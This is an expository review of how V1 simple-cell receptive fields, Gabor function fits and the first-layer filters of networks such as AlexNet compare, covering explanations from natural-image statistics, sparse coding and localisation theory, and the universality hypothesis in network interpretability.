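# Gabor-like first-layer filters, V1 simple cells and the claim that brains and networks converge

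## Simple cells, Gabor functions and the first layer of AlexNet

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons, called simple cells, fire when an edge or bar of one orientation falls at one position in the visual field, but not when it is rotated or moved aside. Artificial neural networks trained to sort photographs develop small striped patterns in their first layer that look much like physiologists' maps of simple cells. Engineers don't design these patterns; they emerge during training. Both the patterns and the maps resemble a Gabor function, which is a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped curve.

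Researchers often cite the resemblance between simple cells and first-layer filters as evidence for brain–network convergence, the claim that trained networks and brains arrive at similar features. Some attribute the resemblance to the statistics of natural images. Others take it as the first sign of features that all capable vision systems share, and still others see only a partial overlap between systems that work under similar constraints. All three interpretations start from electrode recordings in the cortex of cats and monkeys and from plots of a network's weights.

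### Mapping receptive fields in V1

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it, together with the pattern of light and dark there that excites or inhibits it. Stephen Kuffler showed in 1953 that retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, have round receptive fields and respond in opposite ways to light in a small central disc and light in the ring around it. The lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, has cells with the same kind of receptive field.

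Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, applied this method to V1, for which "striate cortex" is an older name. They anaesthetised 24 cats, immobilised the eyes with a muscle relaxant and advanced a sharpened tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the impulses of a single neuron. At first, round spots of light produced almost no response. Then, in 1958, after several hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument that lit the retina, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel put it (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). The edge of the glass, rather than the dot, had triggered the response by casting a faint line of shadow across the retina at an angle that happened to suit the cell.

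The mapping was slow. Hubel and Wiesel shone a spot about one degree across (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length) on one place after another, for about a second each time. If the cell fired faster during the light, they marked that place on paper as excitatory. If the light silenced the cell, or the cell fired when the light went off, they marked the place as inhibitory. One map had an upright inhibitory strip, one degree wide and four degrees long, with excitatory regions on both sides. A spot large enough to cover that cell's whole field had no effect. They recorded from several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, which they watched for two to nine hours each.

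These maps explained why orientation mattered. Another cell had an excitatory central strip with inhibitory flanks, and it responded strongly to a vertical slit of light measuring one degree by eight. A horizontal slit of the same size produced no response, even though it crossed the centre of the field, where a small spot alone had made the cell fire. The vertical slit filled the excitatory strip and missed the flanks, while the horizontal one covered a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancelled.

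The later and larger study, *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962), covered 303 cells (233 simple and 70 complex) from 40 cats. A cell counted as simple if its field had distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions, if light added up within each region, if the two kinds of region opposed each other, and if a map of the regions was enough to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to other shapes. The last condition matters most for the comparison with networks, because it means that the cell's response is roughly a weighted sum of the light at each point, with positive weights in excitatory regions and negative weights in inhibitory ones.

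The regions of a simple cell lay side by side with straight, parallel borders. Tilting a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. Forty cells had a narrow centre with matching flanks, 38 had a narrow centre with unequal flanks, 17 had just one excitatory and one inhibitory region, and 21 had a broad, diffuse centre between two concentrated flanks. The other 117 of the 233 simple cells are not in this breakdown because Hubel and Wiesel had studied them mainly with moving stimuli. They acknowledged that some of these cells might have shown complex properties on closer study, so the count of 233 may be too high.

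A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it tolerates small shifts of position. One responded to a slit at the right tilt anywhere in a field of two by three degrees. Another responded to a vertical edge anywhere along 16 degrees. Small spots were of little use for mapping these cells because they either had no effect or drew a mixed response from the whole field. Widening the slit made one complex cell's response fall off rapidly, whereas it should have strengthened the response if light added up within a region. No single map of positive and negative values reproduces that behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel suggested a two-step wiring scheme in which a simple cell adds up the signals of several geniculate cells whose round fields lie in a row, and a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that share an orientation and differ slightly in position.

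In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel reported the same classes of cell in macaque and spider monkeys that they had found in cats. The monkeys' receptive fields were smaller on average, and their cells were even more sensitive to changes of orientation. A small proportion also responded selectively to colour, which is relevant to AlexNet's coloured filters.

### The Gabor function

A map of excitatory and inhibitory regions is only a drawing, and physiologists who wanted to compare hundreds of cells needed a formula. The one that caught on came from communication theory, where Dennis Gabor had used it in 1946 to describe signals in time. Marcelja proposed it for simple cells in one dimension, and John Daugman extended the idea to two dimensions in 1985. In its usual form the function is

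$$g(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi)$$

with

$$x' = (x-x_0)\cos\theta + (y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -(x-x_0)\sin\theta + (y-y_0)\cos\theta.$$

The exponential is the bell-shaped envelope and the cosine is the wave. Eight numbers fix the shape:

- $A$ is the amplitude, or the overall strength of the response.
- $x_0$ and $y_0$ give the position of the centre.
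- $\theta$ is the direction in which the wave runs, so the stripes lie at right angles to it.
- $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the widths of the envelope across the stripes and along them.
- $f$ is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. Its inverse is the wavelength.
- $\varphi$ is the phase, which sets where the stripes fall under the envelope.

Phase accounts for much of the variety in the cats' receptive fields. At $\varphi = 0$ the function has an excitatory stripe in the middle and equal inhibitory flanks, and at 180 degrees the signs swap. At 90 degrees it has two main regions of opposite sign side by side, which suits it to detecting an edge. Values in between give unequal flanks. The 21 cells with a diffuse centre and concentrated flanks fit less well, because the envelope of a Gabor function is always highest in the middle.

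Daugman's theoretical result concerns how precisely a single filter can register both where a pattern is and what its spatial frequency is. The two aims conflict. A filter needs to span many cycles to separate one frequency from a similar one, and it needs to be small to pin down a position. Gabor had shown that for signals in time the product of the two uncertainties cannot fall below a fixed minimum. For images there are two coordinates of position, $x$ and $y$, and two of frequency, $u$ and $v$, and the limit becomes

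$$\Delta x\,\Delta u \ge \frac{1}{4\pi}, \qquad \Delta y\,\Delta v \ge \frac{1}{4\pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta x\,\Delta y\,\Delta u\,\Delta v \ge \frac{1}{16\pi^2}.$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the standard deviation of the filter's squared magnitude along $x$, and $\Delta u$ is the same quantity for its Fourier transform, which describes the filter as a sum of pure waves. For a Gabor function with envelope width $\sigma$, $\Delta x$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ and $\Delta u$ is $1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so their product is exactly $1/(4\pi)$ whatever the value of $\sigma$. Daugman showed that two-dimensional Gabor functions reach the joint minimum.

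Since $\sigma$ drops out, every member of the family reaches the same minimum, whether its envelope is wide or narrow, round or long. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a cat's simple cells would have particular proportions, yet Daugman found that real cells keep to a restricted range of width-to-length ratios. The functions that reach this minimum exactly are also complex-valued, and each amounts to a cosine filter paired with a sine filter. A simple cell has only one real-valued profile, so the theorem applies to it approximately.

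The formula also yields a prediction for how sharply a cell should be tuned to orientation. Take a round envelope, with $\sigma$ equal to 0.4 of a wavelength, and a grating, which is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Give the grating the filter's preferred frequency $f$, turn it by an angle $\alpha$ from the preferred orientation, and slide it across the field to find the largest response. As a share of the best possible response, this is

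$$R(\alpha) = \exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 d^2), \qquad d = 2f\sin(\alpha/2),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the turned grating and the preferred one on a plot of $u$ against $v$. With $\sigma = 0.4/f$ this simplifies to $\exp(-12.6\,\sin^2(\alpha/2))$. For a turn of 30 degrees, $\sin^2 15°$ is 0.067, the exponent is −0.85 and the response is about 43%. At 60 degrees it is 4%. At 90 degrees the formula gives 0.2%, and a second term, which is negligible at small angles, can at most double that, so the response stays well below 1%.

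At 10 degrees, however, this filter still gives 91% of its best response, a much gentler decline than Hubel and Wiesel described. Part of the difference comes from the round envelope. If the envelope is twice as long along the stripes, the response falls to 68% at 10 degrees and 4% at 30. Neurons also have a firing threshold, which removes the weaker responses, and a long thin slit is a stricter test of orientation than a grating. The linear formula therefore predicts the preferred orientation correctly but doesn't fully account for the sharpness of the tuning.

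### Testing the fit

Jones and Palmer (1987), at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a direct test on cats, using simple cells they had measured in two independent ways. First, they flashed small bright and dark spots at random positions and averaged the spots that came shortly before each impulse, which gave a numerical version of the old pencil maps. They also used drifting gratings, a method that Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) applied to 36 simple cells in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*. They showed the gratings in random order from a 16 by 16 array of frequencies and orientations that covered each neuron's responsive range.

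Jones and Palmer then fitted a Gabor function to each cell's map by minimizing the squared error, and examined the residual, what remained of the map after they subtracted the fit. Any regular feature of simple cells that the formula lacks, such as an extra stripe or a bend, would appear in the residual as a pattern. The residuals had no spatial structure and were statistically indistinguishable from random error. The residuals for the grating data were also small everywhere and had no structure, but Jones and Palmer had no equally rigorous test for them.

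The agreement between the two measurements is arguably the more impressive result. A cell that sums light linearly should yield the same Gabor parameters from spots as from gratings, and most of the estimates were highly correlated. This supports the assumption of linearity, which is needed to describe a cell as a filter. The phases were spread uniformly, so the cells did not fall into one group tuned to bars and another tuned to edges. Some fields had staggered subregions, with one stripe shifted lengthwise against the next. A Gabor function can reproduce this if its envelope tilts relative to the wave, which requires a ninth parameter.

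A residual without structure means the formula misses nothing larger than the measurement noise. With eight or nine adjustable numbers per cell, other smooth striped functions might well pass the same test. Derivatives of a Gaussian look very similar, and both families remain in use as models of V1, as in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, from January 2025. The result also covers only simple cells, and V1 contains many neurons that no Gabor function describes. Jones and Palmer called the function a "useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of simple receptive fields, which seems about right. They also inferred that evolution had arrived at an optimal strategy for sampling images, but the fit alone does not establish that, since a receptive field could have this shape for some other reason.

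### Convolution and AlexNet's 96 filters

The network in the comparison is usually AlexNet, which won the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising the contents of photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, started every filter as random noise and trained the network on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. After each small batch of images, the training procedure adjusted all the weights slightly to make the correct labels more probable. Nothing in this procedure refers to edges or stripes, and apart from resizing and cropping the photographs, the only preparation was to subtract the average training image.

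AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer consists of filters, small grids of learned weights that the network applies directly to the pixels at each position. To apply a filter, the network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. Then it moves the grid a few pixels along and repeats the sum with the same weights. For a filter $w$ on an image $I$ with colour channels $c$, the output at grid position $(i,j)$ is

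$$h(i,j) = \max\!\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{m,n} w_c(m,n)\, I_c(si+m,\; sj+n)\Big),$$

where $b$ is a constant that the network also learns and $s$ is the step, which in AlexNet is four pixels. Setting negative sums to zero made training several times faster than the smoother functions in common use until then.

Without the zero cut-off, a first-layer unit computes the same weighted sum that defines a simple cell. The cut-off also has a counterpart in the cell, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the comparison is fair in principle. A filter's positive weights mark where light excites the unit and its negative weights mark where light inhibits it, so a picture of the weights shows the unit's receptive field. This isn't true in later layers, where the weights apply to the outputs of other filters and have no direct meaning as light and dark. Engineers can read a filter's weights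 directly, while physiologists must infer a cell's weights from noisy impulses.

Some of the likeness is by design, though. The engineers chose the size of the grid, so every first-layer filter is local before training begins. They also made the network apply each filter everywhere in the image, whereas each neuron in the cortex has its own place and its own connections. Training produces the stripes and their orientations and frequencies, so these are the parts of the resemblance that need explaining.

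AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 weights (the 3 is for red, green and blue), which add up to just under 35,000 of the network's 60 million weights. Displayed as images, many of the trained filters are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edges, in a range of orientations and frequencies. Others are soft blobs of colour with no stripes, which Gabor functions describe poorly. Researchers had fitted Gabor functions to cat simple cells, but Krizhevsky and colleagues only showed the AlexNet filters in a figure, so at this stage the filters' likeness to simple cells is a judgement by eye. Sparse coding, which represents each image as a sum of a few patterns from a learned set, had already produced similar striped patterns in the 1990s without any labels.

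AlexNet was too large for the memory of one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it over two, with 48 of the first-layer filters on each. Second-layer filters received input only from first-layer filters on the same processor. After training, one processor held mostly colour-blind filters, with similar weights for red, green and blue, and the other held mostly colour-specific ones. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which processor held the colour-specific filters could change. Both halves were trained on the same images and labels, so the split must come from how the engineers divided the connections. Evidently, a regular pattern in the first layer can have more to do with hardware than with vision.

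Later networks have the same two kinds of filter. In InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, most first-layer units are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to a change from one colour to something near its opposite. These filters are messier than their equivalents in other networks, probably because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, each the negative of the other. A unit's output cannot go below zero, so the unit misses its pattern when light and dark are reversed, but its partner detects it. The cats had both versions too, with 23 symmetrical fields around an excitatory centre and 17 around an inhibitory one. Some units in InceptionV1's second layer take input from both members of a pair, along with other filters of similar orientation. They respond to an edge whichever side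 is dark, and its exact position makes little difference. In this they are much like complex cells, which Hubel and Wiesel thought took their input from simple cells.

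## The explanation from image statistics

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and where brightness changes abruptly, it tends to do so along a line, because objects have edges. The first explanation of the resemblance is that simple cells and first-layer filters both adapt to these regularities. Even a patch a few pixels wide contains them, so almost any system that adapts to photographs should pick them up, whatever it does with them afterwards. If so, the likeness between V1 and AlexNet's first layer is not evidence that the network's deeper layers resemble later visual areas.

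### Sparse coding

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a model that had no labels and no task except to describe image patches economically. The model rebuilds each patch $I(x,y)$ as a sum of learned patterns $p_i(x,y)$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that changes from patch to patch. Training minimises

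$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,p_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \beta\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, where $\beta$ sets its weight, $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a function such as $\log(1+x^2)$. For the same sum of squares, the penalty is lower for a few large coefficients than for many small ones. With $\sigma = 1$, for example, the coefficients 2 and 0 give a penalty of $\log 5$, or about 1.6, while two coefficients of $\sqrt 2$ give $2\log 3$, or about 2.2.

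Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed and adjusts the coefficients until $E$ has almost stopped falling. After every 100 patches, it changes the patterns, adding to each one a little of the reconstruction error in proportion to that pattern's coefficient. It also rescales the patterns to keep the variance equal across coefficients. Otherwise the patterns could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

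Olshausen and Field took 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs to boost high spatial frequencies, because low ones carry most of the variance and would otherwise dominate the squared error. The 192 patterns started as random noise. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority were localised and oriented, and each responded to a limited band of spatial frequencies. The bands averaged 1.1 octaves in width (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in simple cells. The patterns averaged 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells.

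The localised stripes depend on the photographs as well as the algorithm. Olshausen and Field used artificial images to show that the penalty does not produce them from every input. When they built the images from a few active pixels, the model learned single pixels, and when they built them from a few gratings, it learned gratings.

Earlier attempts had often used principal components analysis, which finds the direction in which patches vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. In photographs, these depend mainly on the distance between the two pixels and hardly at all on where in the patch they lie, so the components are waves that cross the whole patch. An edge forms where waves of many frequencies line up. Olshausen and Field noted that scrambling this alignment destroys the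 edges but leaves the pairwise correlations intact, so the principal components look identical.

A related method, independent component analysis (ICA), finds filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, which in practice means far from Gaussian. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, ran ICA and principal component analysis on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The principal components were again waves, but many ICA filters were localised. Information about where things are in an image seems to lie mostly in correlations among three or more pixels.

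### How closely sparse models match V1

Sparse coding and ICA produce filters that broadly resemble simple-cell receptive fields, but they don't reproduce the right mixture of shapes. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, fitted Gabor functions to 70 simple cells from macaques and plotted the width and length of each envelope in wavelengths ($\sigma_x f$ and $\sigma_y f$). Both methods gave filters with too many stripes and almost none of the blob-like fields, broadly tuned for orientation, that are common in monkey V1. Ringach did not think this refuted the principle behind the models, since the predicted shapes depend on the choice of images, how they are filtered beforehand and the exact algorithm.

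Later work supports that caution. Rehn and Sommer changed the penalty to limit the number of active units instead of their total activity, and their model learned blobs and long edge detectors as well as the usual striped patches. But its learning rule adjusted each connection using information about many distant neurons, which is implausible in a brain. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) removed that requirement. The model's 1,536 units communicate by brief impulses and inhibit one another, and each connection changes according to its own strength and the activity of the two cells it joins. On a plot like Ringach's, the learned shapes covered the whole range of the macaque data. However, the comparison used only the 116 of 250 macaque receptive fields that a Gabor function could sensibly describe, and covering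 the same range is a weaker result than matching how common each shape is.

Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, built a more realistic network, with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and learning rules based on the timing of impulses. Of its 400 excitatory cells, 369 fitted a Gabor function with less than 10% error. Their shapes fell within the range measured in cats and macaques, though some of the measured shapes had no counterpart in the model.

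*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) proposes that sparse coding also explains the weak departures from linearity that physiologists see in simple cells, which a plain filter can't. When there are more patterns than the images have dimensions, the patterns overlap, and a unit's response to a patch depends partly on how strongly the other units respond. The response is then no longer exactly a weighted sum of the pixels.

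All these models learn their filters from photographs, but V1 already has some orientation-selective cells before an animal has seen anything. This counts against the idea that each animal learns its filters from scenes, though image statistics could shape a brain in other ways. Ringach describes the theories as claims about optimisation "during evolution or development", and natural selection could have favoured wiring that suits natural scenes. The same learning rules might also start to form oriented fields before the eyes open, when spontaneous waves of firing cross the retina and neighbouring cells tend to fire together, much as neighbouring pixels tend to match. Neither answer is established, and together they make the explanation harder to refute, because it can fit tuning that appears before or after visual experience.

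### Random labels and frozen filters

AlexNet's training had no sparsity penalty. It rewarded correct labels, so its filters might owe their form to their usefulness for recognising objects. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why*, tested this on convolutional networks. They needed a measure that could compare whole sets of filters, and they took the principal components $u_i$ of small image patches, which are roughly waves of different spatial frequencies, and calculated how strongly the filters $w_1, \dots, w_K$ respond to each, as a root mean square:

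$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1\cdot u_i)^2 + \dots + (w_K\cdot u_i)^2}{K}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of filters. The values $e_i$ form the layer's energy profile, which peaks at intermediate frequencies in trained networks and is nearly flat in untrained ones. Chowers and Weiss correlated the profiles of different networks, mainly VGG11, a standard network with 11 layers of weights. They trained it on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on faces (CelebA).

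| Energy profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 with different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18, a network of another design | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| After training and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The most informative correlations are those between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels. A network trained on random labels can only memorise its training images, because the labels are unrelated to what the images show, yet its first layer ends up with nearly the same profile. Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. Deep VGG networks did just as well on CIFAR-10 this way, because the later layers adjusted to the random filters. Sensitivity to intermediate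 frequencies may suit object recognition, but these networks did not need it in the first layer.

These results are the best evidence that the first layer reveals little about deeper ones. Two networks can share a first-layer profile even if one has learned categories and the other has memorised noise, and they can classify equally well even if only one has a trained first layer. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019) also supports this conclusion. Its first-layer units learned to respond to oriented edges, corners and spots without labels, and a classifier could then use them without further adjustment.

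To explain the common profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network, with one layer of filters, no zero cut-off and an output that averages over all positions. They assumed that patches are uncorrelated with one another and that labels are uncorrelated with each principal component. Let $\lambda_i^2$ be the average squared strength of component $i$ in the training patches, $\eta$ the size of each training step and $t$ the number of steps. If the starting weights are small, the profile is

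$$e_i \propto \frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\eta^2\lambda_i^2}\,\lambda_i.$$

Labels do not appear in the formula. In any finite training set, the labels have small accidental correlations with every component, and the size of these correlations is proportional to $\lambda_i$, whatever the labels mean.

For a strong component with $\lambda^2 = 1$, a weak one with $\lambda^2 = 0.01$, and $\eta = 0.5$, the formula gives sensitivities of 2 and 0.2 after one step, a ratio of 10:1. By step 10, the strong component's sensitivity is 4.00, nearly its limit, since $1-0.5^{10}$ is 0.999. The weak one's is 1.96, since $1-0.995^{10}$ is 0.049, so the ratio is about 2:1. The two sensitivities are equal at around step 21. In the limit they are 4 and 40, a ratio of 1:10.

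That limit is whitening, which rescales the components of a signal so that they are uncorrelated and equally strong. A component with a tenth of another's amplitude gets ten times the sensitivity, so both produce responses of the same size. Real training stops well before this point. Low frequencies are the strong components in photographs, and the network has already whitened them, so sensitivity rises with frequency at first. The highest frequencies are so weak that the network has barely begun to learn them, so sensitivity falls again, leaving a peak at middle frequencies.

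The formula also fits ordinary networks with many layers. Its correlation with their profiles was 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random starting weights. Chowers and Weiss chose the value of $t$ that fitted best, which improves the match, but they also tested the theory by changing the data. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 categories with ten groups sorted by the strength of one component, so that labels and components correlated, the profiles for true and random labels no longer resembled each other. When they amplified one component in every image, the profile changed as the formula predicts.

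None of this explains why the filters look like Gabor functions. The energy profile stays the same under any orthogonal transformation of the set, which replaces the filters with mixtures of each other. A set of waves that each fill the whole grid can therefore have the same profile as a set of small oriented patches. The profile shows which frequencies a layer responds to, but not whether any single filter is localised or oriented. VGG11's filters are also only 3 × 3 pixels, too small for a pattern with several stripes. According to *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles*, ICA yields filters that are localised, oriented and limited to a band of frequencies, but principal components and symmetric whitening, a standard form of whitening, do not.

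### Why filters become localised

Convolutional networks are poor evidence on localisation because their filters are small by design. Engineers modelled these networks on Hubel and Wiesel's findings, so the likeness to V1 might partly reflect what the engineers borrowed. A fully connected network is a fairer test, because every first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel and the design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours.

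Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained such a network, with 100 hidden units, on synthetic images of 28 × 28 pixels. To make the images, they drew smooth random patterns from a Gaussian distribution and passed each pixel through a function that pushes values towards two extremes, turning soft transitions into sharp edges. The network had to tell coarse patterns from fine ones. It got more than 98% right, and about half its units developed weights concentrated in one small region, while the other half learned waves across the whole image. The localised fields were spread over the image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network.

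Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with exactly the same pairwise correlations but no sharp edges. It was only slightly less accurate, yet none of its units became localised. They traced the difference to one term in the learning dynamics of a single unit. In outline, its weights $w$ change as

$$\dot w = k_2\,C\,w + k_4\,\Delta T(w,w,w),$$

where $C$ contains the correlations between pairs of pixels and $\Delta T$ contains the part of the correlations among four pixels that the pairs do not account for. (The factors $k_2$ and $k_4$ depend on the labels and on the unit's current state.) For Gaussian images $\Delta T$ is zero. The remaining term treats all positions alike and only strengthens or weakens whole waves, so the weights settle into a few waves, much as in principal components analysis. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the $\Delta T$ term but kept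 the sharp-edged images, localisation disappeared too.

Only some non-Gaussian distributions produce localized receptive fields. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2024) found in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* that, in this setting, the outcome depends on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution, positive when extreme values are common enough to form heavy tails, and −2, the lowest possible value, when every pixel is either fully dark or fully light.

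Early in training, the push on each weight depends on the correlation between that pixel and the unit's total input. Suppose this correlation is 0.2 for one pixel and 0.8 for another. With Gaussian images, the pushes are 0.16 and 0.64, in the same 1:4 ratio. With two-valued pixels, Lufkin and colleagues' equation gives 0.16 and 0.82, or about 1:5. If the weights in one neighbourhood are slightly larger than the rest, their lead therefore grows until the unit responds to little outside that neighbourhood. When excess kurtosis is clearly positive, the effect reverses and the weights spread out into waves. In 26 of 28 runs, the equation correctly predicted the pixel where the weights would peak.

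Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a single unit trained on data from an elliptical distribution learns a sinusoidal wave instead of a localised filter, however far the data are from Gaussian. Elliptical distributions have elliptical contours of equal probability, and they include the Gaussian and many heavy-tailed relatives. Simulations with three of these distributions confirmed the result. ICA, by contrast, learned localised filters from data with strongly positive excess kurtosis, so the two routes to localised filters depend on different properties of the images.

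On real photographs, the reply to the borrowed-architecture objection holds only with some help from the training method. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), fully connected networks trained on the large ImageNet-21k collection had largely structureless first-layer weights without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image, such as shifted crops and mirror images. With augmentation, the weights became localised, and more so as the training set grew. Neyshabur also obtained local filters in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), using a training method that drives many weights to zero.

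Redman and colleagues pruned a network in stages. After each round of training, they deleted the 30% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training and trained again. The 3% of weights left after ten rounds formed compact clusters when the training images were photographs, but had no obvious structure when the images were Gaussian copies with the same average and pairwise correlations. As with Ingrosso and Goldt's synthetic edges, the clusters therefore depended on image statistics beyond the average and pairwise correlations.

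Redman and colleagues found kurtosis above the Gaussian value in their networks, which they saw as conflicting with Lufkin's theory. But they measured the kurtosis of the units' summed inputs, whereas the theory concerns individual pixels. Lufkin and colleagues argue that summed inputs are the wrong quantity to measure. The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it seems, although nobody has yet shown that the theory holds for photographs.

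The explanation has a larger gap in accounting for orientation. The units in Lufkin and colleagues' model become localised but prefer no orientation, and the researchers suggest that noise in the input may be one thing the model lacks. Fully connected networks can learn more V1-like filters from photographs. In *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012), a network that removed noise from 17 × 17 patches learned patterns resembling those of sparse coding, without convolution or labels. For networks trained to classify, however, no one has yet derived oriented stripes from the statistics of photographs.

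## The case for universality across networks and brains

If image statistics account for first-layer filters, the resemblance between networks and brains may end at the first layer. Other researchers treat these filters as the first known case of a wider pattern. The best-known statement of this view is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers at OpenAI on studying networks one unit and one connection at a time.

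### From Gabor filters to the universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic elements of a network. A feature is a unit, or a fixed combination of units in one layer, that responds to a describable property of the image, such as a curve at a certain angle. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks.

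Their argument for universality starts from the almost undisputed finding that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. If later layers also contain meaningful features, they argued, it would not be surprising for different networks to form the same ones there too. If networks share features across several consecutive layers, they would naturally connect them in the same ways, so circuits would recur as well. And if networks of different designs learn the same features, brains might too.

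Each step extrapolates from the one before, and the first step assumes that a network's first layer is typical of the later ones. It may not be, because the random-label experiments suggest that image statistics can make first layers agree regardless of the task. Later features presumably depend more on the task, so the claim that they agree needs separate evidence.

The essay's main example is the curve detector. In an early layer of InceptionV1, a family of units responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit prefers a different orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees. Olah and colleagues checked this in seven ways. For instance, they adjusted an image to make a unit fire as strongly as possible, which produced a curve, and they tested the units on artificial curves, straight lines and sharp corners. They also examined the weights and found that each curve detector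 receives positive input from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative input from detectors of the opposite orientation. When they set weights of this kind by hand, the units behaved much like the learned ones.

Olah and colleagues presented curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) as evidence that the same features recur across networks. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse pattern on the other. They also saw some of these low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

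Olah and colleagues described this evidence as "anecdotal" because they had not compared networks systematically. Earlier researchers had found units in different networks with highly correlated responses, but Olah and colleagues did not think this showed that the networks had learned the same features. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. To demonstrate universality properly, researchers would need to establish what several features respond to, find those features in many networks, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

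Whether universality holds matters for interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside networks. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and apply it to one network after another. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this second case to doing biology if every species had cells with different organelles. They thought the study of circuits could continue without universality, but that each result would be much less useful.

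They also proposed testing whether a feature first found in networks could later be found in an animal, which would be "extremely strong evidence". Curve detectors could not count as a prediction about the brain because neuroscientists already knew about curve-sensitive neurons. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

### High-low frequency detectors

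*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 of these units in one early layer of InceptionV1. They typically fire where a sharply focused object, such as a hummingbird's head with its tiny feathers, meets a blurred background. The contrast in detail is a clue that an object ends there, although the units also fire at changes in texture that aren't object boundaries.

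To see how the network builds these detectors, Schubert and colleagues split the incoming weights into two components. One component draws on units that respond to fine detail at almost any orientation, and the other on units that respond to coarse patterns. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights from the fine-detail units on its left side and negative ones on its right. The weights from the coarse-pattern units are reversed. Rotating this arrangement gives the detectors for other orientations. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to find boundaries.

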